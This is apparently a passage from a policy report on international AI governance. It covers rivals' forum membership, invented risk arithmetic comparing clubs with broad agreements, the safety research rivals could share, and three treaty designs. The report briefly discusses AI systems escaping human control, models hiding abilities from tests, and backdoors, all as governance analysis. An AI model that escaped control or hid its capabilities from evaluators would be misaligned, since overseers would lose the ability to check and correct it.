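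Part of the pattern may also come from the scoring, because one scale gives points for emphasising openness and the other measures only open membership. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked whether other coders would give the same scores. One of their predictions was that WAICO would appeal more to developing countries than to the advanced economies that dominate Western-led bodies. The founders named in press reports a month later fit this prediction, although most of the 29 have not been named.

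If states split into different forums because they want different rules, those forums' documents should diverge. Researchers at Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. They had expected fragmentation along geopolitical lines, but found that the bodies were arriving at similar priorities. This is some evidence that disagreement over content is not what keeps rivals apart. But most of these bodies settled their membership long before AI became an issue, so their documents are weak evidence of how states choose new groups.

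States also use forums strategically. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), a government can move to a new venue, leave an old one, create its own or play several against each other. One motive is to placate critics at home by shifting an issue to a "toothless forum". The American endorsement in New Delhi, so soon after the vote against the UN panel, would fit that motive, but it would fit a sincere preference for voluntary cooperation equally well.

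Natorski (2025) concluded in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments keep the decisive say over agendas and negotiations, even where companies and civil society take part. He drew on public documents and direct observation of the military AI summits and UN meetings. His finding supports looking to governments to explain who was included. But Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that most research concentrates on the superpowers and overlooks middle powers. Middle powers hosted or co-hosted most of the meetings in the table, and so decided whom to invite.

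### Limits of the comparison

The eight cases are prominent agreements, most of them with a known dispute over membership, so they probably overstate how often rivalry decides who joins. The political scientist Johannes Geith and colleagues coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions in earlier work, which Guey and colleagues build on. Many of those institutions may have ordinary membership questions that nobody writes about.

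The 17 rows are also not independent. Three of them are successive texts from one series of military summits, and the same few governments convened most of the others. Several possible causes changed together in early 2025, when the United States got a new president, its relations with Europe worsened and the summits moved away from safety. With so few cases, no comparison can fully separate these causes.

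The evidence is weakest on motives, because governments disclose their reasons selectively and often not at all. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer reporters' questions about the 2024 military text, according to Fortune (2024), and Britain would not say whether it had kept China out of the testing plan. The nuclear case is better documented mainly because it is older. Declassified files show that France, an American ally, resisted stricter export rules in meetings that were secret at the time. The files on Bletchley and Seoul may also show disagreements that were kept private.

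## Whether layered membership lowers catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large, possibly irreversible harm from misuse of AI, an accident, loss of control over AI, or war. Leaving a rival out of an agreement defeats the purpose for some of these dangers but does no harm for others, depending on how many states have to cooperate before anyone is safer.

### How many states have to cooperate

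In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems roughly by what solving them requires. Some need only one good effort. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a single country with a suitable rocket could protect everyone. Others depend on whoever does least. Smallpox had to disappear from every country because one remaining outbreak could have spread it again. Others require states to hold back together, as when they stop testing nuclear weapons, although each might prefer to continue while the others stop.

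Testing science most resembles deflecting an asteroid, because one capable actor could do the work for everyone. If one institute worked out how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability and published the method, every government could use it. The network of safety institutes can write good testing guides without China, and Britain could probably write them alone. But a method helps only where developers use it, so many states have to adopt it even if only a few develop it.

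Engineered viruses and AI systems that escape human control are weakest-link risks, much like smallpox, because the least careful actor alone can cause a disaster. A small group can deal with these risks only if it includes every developer able to cause the disaster, or if its members can stop outsiders from gaining that ability, for example by refusing to sell them chips.

Developers who cut safety work to stay ahead of one another can stop racing only if they hold back together. The group can be very small, but it has to include the right members. Ten allies without China could not end a race that China is in, whereas the United States and China might slow it on their own for a time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese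 company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would probably last a couple of years, until the next developer caught up.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that the risks are independent, so an accident at one doesn't change the chance of an accident at another. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The chance that all three get through the year without a catastrophe is then 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.941, which leaves a 5.9 percent chance of at least one.

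Now suppose A and B form a strict club and cut their risks to 1 percent each, while C stays outside at 2 percent. The chance of a safe year rises to 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.9605, which leaves a risk of 3.95 percent. If all three instead accept a weak agreement that cuts each one's risk to 1.5 percent, the chance of a safe year is 0.985 × 0.985 × 0.985, or 0.9557, which leaves a risk of 4.43 percent.

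| Arrangement (invented numbers) | A | B | C | Catastrophe within a year | Within ten years, if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5.88% | 45% |
| Weak agreement of all three | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.43% | 36% |
| Strict club of A and B | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3.95% | 33% |
| Club plus weak agreement | 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 3.46% | 30% |

Catastrophic risk is about half a percentage point lower under the club than under the weak agreement, but C's reaction could easily reverse that. If C hurries because A and B have shut it out, and its own risk rises above about 2.5 percent, the weak agreement would have been the better choice. The club would be worse than no agreement only if C's risk reached almost 4 percent.

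The result also depends on how much of the danger comes from the club's members. With two outsiders like C, the risk is almost the same under the club and the weak agreement, at about 5.9 percent. With three, the risk is lower under the weak agreement, at 7.3 percent compared with 7.8 percent under the club.

Having both layers gives the best result, provided that neither undermines the other. C has to keep to the weak agreement even though the club excludes it, and A and B must not settle for the weak standard themselves. The weak agreement also has to change what C does. If it is a declaration that C signs and ignores, C stays at 2 percent and the total goes back to 3.95 percent. The broad AI agreements so far are probably closer to such a declaration, since governments at the Paris and New Delhi summits promised almost nothing on safety.

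The assumption of independence is doubtful, because developers train their models in similar ways and may trust the same flawed tests. At the opposite extreme, anything that defeats a careful developer also defeats every less careful one, so the total risk equals the highest individual risk. The club leaves that total at 2 percent, the same as no agreement, while the weak agreement of all three cuts it to 1.5 percent. This is the pure form of Barrett's smallpox problem. Independent risks behave more like carbon emissions, where every cut counts, because they nearly add up. Three risks of 2 percent sum to 6 percent, close to the exact total of 5.88 percent. The more the developers' failures share a cause, the more it matters to include C.

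### Starting small and letting others in

Small groups usually act faster. The allied cyber agencies published their guidelines less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, while the UN dialogue on AI, open to every state, first met almost two years after the General Assembly decided to create it. Small groups have also done more, since none of the broad declarations led to anything like the joint British and American test of Claude.

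Agreements that start with a few members can also grow without becoming weaker. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a 1998 paper that an organisation that starts with the most willing states, and admits others as their preferences move closer, can end up deeper than one that admits every state at the start.

Suppose five states want limits on pollution of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units. As in Gilligan's example, a vote among all five would produce the middle limit, 3. If the three strictest states form the group first, they choose 2. When the other two join later, the limit stays at 2 if changing it requires everyone's consent. They would join under a limit they dislike only if staying outside had become worse. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group on roughly these terms in 2004, when the main export rules were already in place.

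For AI, this order leaves the least willing state until last, and under weakest-link risk that may be the state whose membership would help most. The newcomer must also want to join, and the allied testing and security groups have so far offered outsiders little that they cannot already read for free. Pax Silica may eventually offer more, since its leading member controls the supply of the best chips. But a strategic rival can found its own group, as China did with WAICO, instead of waiting to join one whose rules its competitor wrote.

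The first members don't have to be allies for the argument to hold, though. The two rivals could start an agreement and admit others later, or both could belong to a core group from the beginning, as in the proposal for a two-track summit. The founders then need to share a worry about the particular danger, even if they agree about little else.

### What exclusion might cost

Critics of layered membership fear that American and Chinese groups will write incompatible rules, letting a country with large data centres pick the laxer set. There is little sign of this in safety rules yet. Pax Silica deals with supply chains and WAICO with training and development, and China's security framework gives developers much of the same advice as the allied guidelines. The danger would be greater if either group made its members choose between the two.

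Faster racing is the more worrying possibility, because in the invented example a rise of only half a percentage point in C's risk would cancel the club's advantage. Much depends on what the club denies outsiders. Being left out of a testing network does not seem to have made Chinese developers less careful, judging by CnAISDA and the Chinese industry's own safety commitments. Losing access to chips matters more. It slows the outsider down, which may keep its models less dangerous for longer, but also gives it a reason to save time on testing.

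Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a club can reduce racing. If the United States and its allies pooled their chips, money and talent, they would have a clear lead and could spend longer on safety. A company with close competitors, or a single country acting alone, would have less time for it.

Belfield accepts that adversaries could feel threatened by what the allies were building. A state that expected to lose the race could accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten escalation, such as sanctions, cyberattacks, a blockade or even military strikes. A lead may therefore reassure its holder but alarm its rivals, so its net effect could be to raise or lower risk.

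A lead may also protect people for less time than it seems to. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year as methods have improved. Even if the leader stays ahead, the outsider still reaches any given level of danger later. The benefit of a lead depends on whether somebody uses the extra time to find safety methods that the outsider will then adopt.

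Excluded governments may also regard the rules as illegitimate, which matters for safety because a club often needs their help. Chips pass through third countries, and companies rent computing power in data centres worldwide. Members can answer part of the complaint by publishing what they do and admitting observers. They can also point to the UN, where every government has a seat, but a UN seat gives no say in the club's decisions. Belfield replies that a project run by several democracies would be more legitimate than one run by a company or a single government. Even if that is true, it may not persuade Beijing or the many developing countries that would also be excluded.

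Finally, a government can use a declaration it has signed as an excuse for not regulating. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the declaration. But critics can also quote the declaration against the government. In the example, a useless declaration does harm only if A and B use it as an excuse to relax the club's stricter standard.

### Safety work that rivals could share

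An agreement can include a rival in some areas of safety work and not others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous it would be for rivals to cooperate in each of four areas of technical research. In the paper, cooperation includes both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means agreeing on a goal and pursuing it separately, as ministers did in their Seoul statement. Collaboration means doing the work together, as the British and American institutes did when they tested a model.

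Rivals have cooperated on sensitive technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. Scientists also often cooperate for their own reasons. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-authors.

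Bucknall and colleagues judge each area by four possible harms:

- The work could make the most capable AI systems more capable still. Training models on human feedback, for instance, was safety research that also made them more useful.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose other secrets. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak.
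- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor, a secret way in, in jointly written software.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
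| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They rate nothing above moderate, and they do not advise rivals to avoid evaluations or infrastructure altogether.

Protocols are the safest layer because they mostly record what everyone already knows. They could include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report to whom, which the planned US-China warning channel still lacks. The main danger is political, because states and companies sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own technology, and a committee of rivals could do that instead of working on safety.

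Verification means checking a claim that a developer or government has made, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The rival learns whether the claim is true, and ideally nothing else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory using only cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution. If rivals developed the verification tools together, one side could build in a way to fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make that harder to hide.

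Their low rating applies to research on verification and may not hold for using the methods. An inspector in a data centre may notice what hardware it contains and how it is guarded. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms control. Better methods could reduce it by letting a machine confirm one fact without a person looking around.

The sensitive part of evaluations is elicitation, the techniques that bring out a model's best performance. Adan and colleagues also wanted to keep these within a small group. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as one such technique, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content would reveal much less than testing whether it can help make a biological weapon. Cyber testing has probably become riskier since the ratings were made in 2025, as the cryptographic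 discoveries of December 2026 suggest.

Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left the benefits of cooperation for later research, so the table cannot show where cooperation would help most. Protocols may be the safest subject partly because cooperating on them would change the least. Verification looks more valuable, since neither the United States nor China is likely to hold back for long without a way to check that the other is doing the same.

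### Membership in three proposals

Several researchers have designed agreements that would go much further than any existing layer. Three of these designs take opposite approaches to when a rival should be involved.

| | Halt to superintelligence | Conditional safety treaty | Allied development project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Belfield |
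| Rivals | The United States and China lead it from the start | Both need to be members | China stays outside; agreements with it come last |
| Other states | Join over time, without a vote | Join for trade and shared benefits | US allies join, with a limited say |
| Who decides | The two rivals, by consensus | Safety institutes set the limit and judge the risk | Mainly the US government |
| What outsiders face | No AI chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | Possible trade disadvantages | Restricted access to the best chips |

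Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers do. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one.

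They would also restrict research on better training methods. At the threefold yearly improvement they cite, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone.

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus, and each would have a veto. The council could add members later. Other states could join the agreement and recommend amendments, but not vote on them. Before leaving, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project to build superintelligence, whether inside or outside the agreement.

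This membership rule suits racing and weakest-link risk, because it begins with the two leading developers and aims to reach everyone else. Its weak point is inspections, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consensus. While the council has only two members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have spies and satellites, which Scher and colleagues count on. Members would also have to reveal a great deal, including where their chips are and the code and data for medium-sized training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They therefore sketch a gradual path that starts with transparency measures between the two rivals.

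*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic plan. The earlier proposals the paper reviews would start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, but this plan would let the safety institutes set the threshold. Developers whose models exceed it would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. They could continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case their government would have to make them pause.

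They say the treaty would need to include the United States and China to be effective, and would ideally also cover military models. They favour attracting other countries with trade advantages and a share in the benefits of AI. One proposal they review would go further by requiring members to restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not meet the common standards.

An international network of safety institutes would be difficult to put in charge because China does not belong to the existing one. The network would have to admit a Chinese institute with the authority to stop a Chinese company, and CnAISDA is not known to have that authority. Otherwise, China would have to obey the findings of a body it does not belong to. The members would also need to agree on what counts as unacceptable. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

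Belfield proposes the reverse order, starting with allies. The United States, its allies and leading Western companies would build the largest AI systems together, in a project like the F-35 fighter jet program. It would start as a pilot, expand, and eventually absorb most separate company and national projects. The US government would make the main decisions and consult the others. China could not join, because Belfield considers the risk of espionage and theft unacceptable. But the last of the plan's five phases would bring agreements with adversaries.

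Merging projects leaves fewer places where something can go wrong than a club of separate developers does. If A and B in the invented example became one developer with a 1 percent risk, and C stayed at 2 percent, the total risk would fall to 2.98 percent, lower than for any arrangement in the table. But this assumes that the joint project would be no riskier than either company was, which may well be false, because Belfield expects it to train systems that few companies could afford to train alone. Merging would also concentrate power, as Belfield acknowledges.

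Belfield ranks the allied project above a private or national one for safety and for avoiding conflict, but last for feasibility. To reassure China, the allies could share edited risk assessments and accept inspections like those in nuclear arms treaties. Several governments would also find it harder than one to hide a training run, which might reassure Beijing somewhat. But if the allies wait until the final phase to negotiate, their lead will be near its greatest, and China will have the most reason to be afraid and the least to bargain with.
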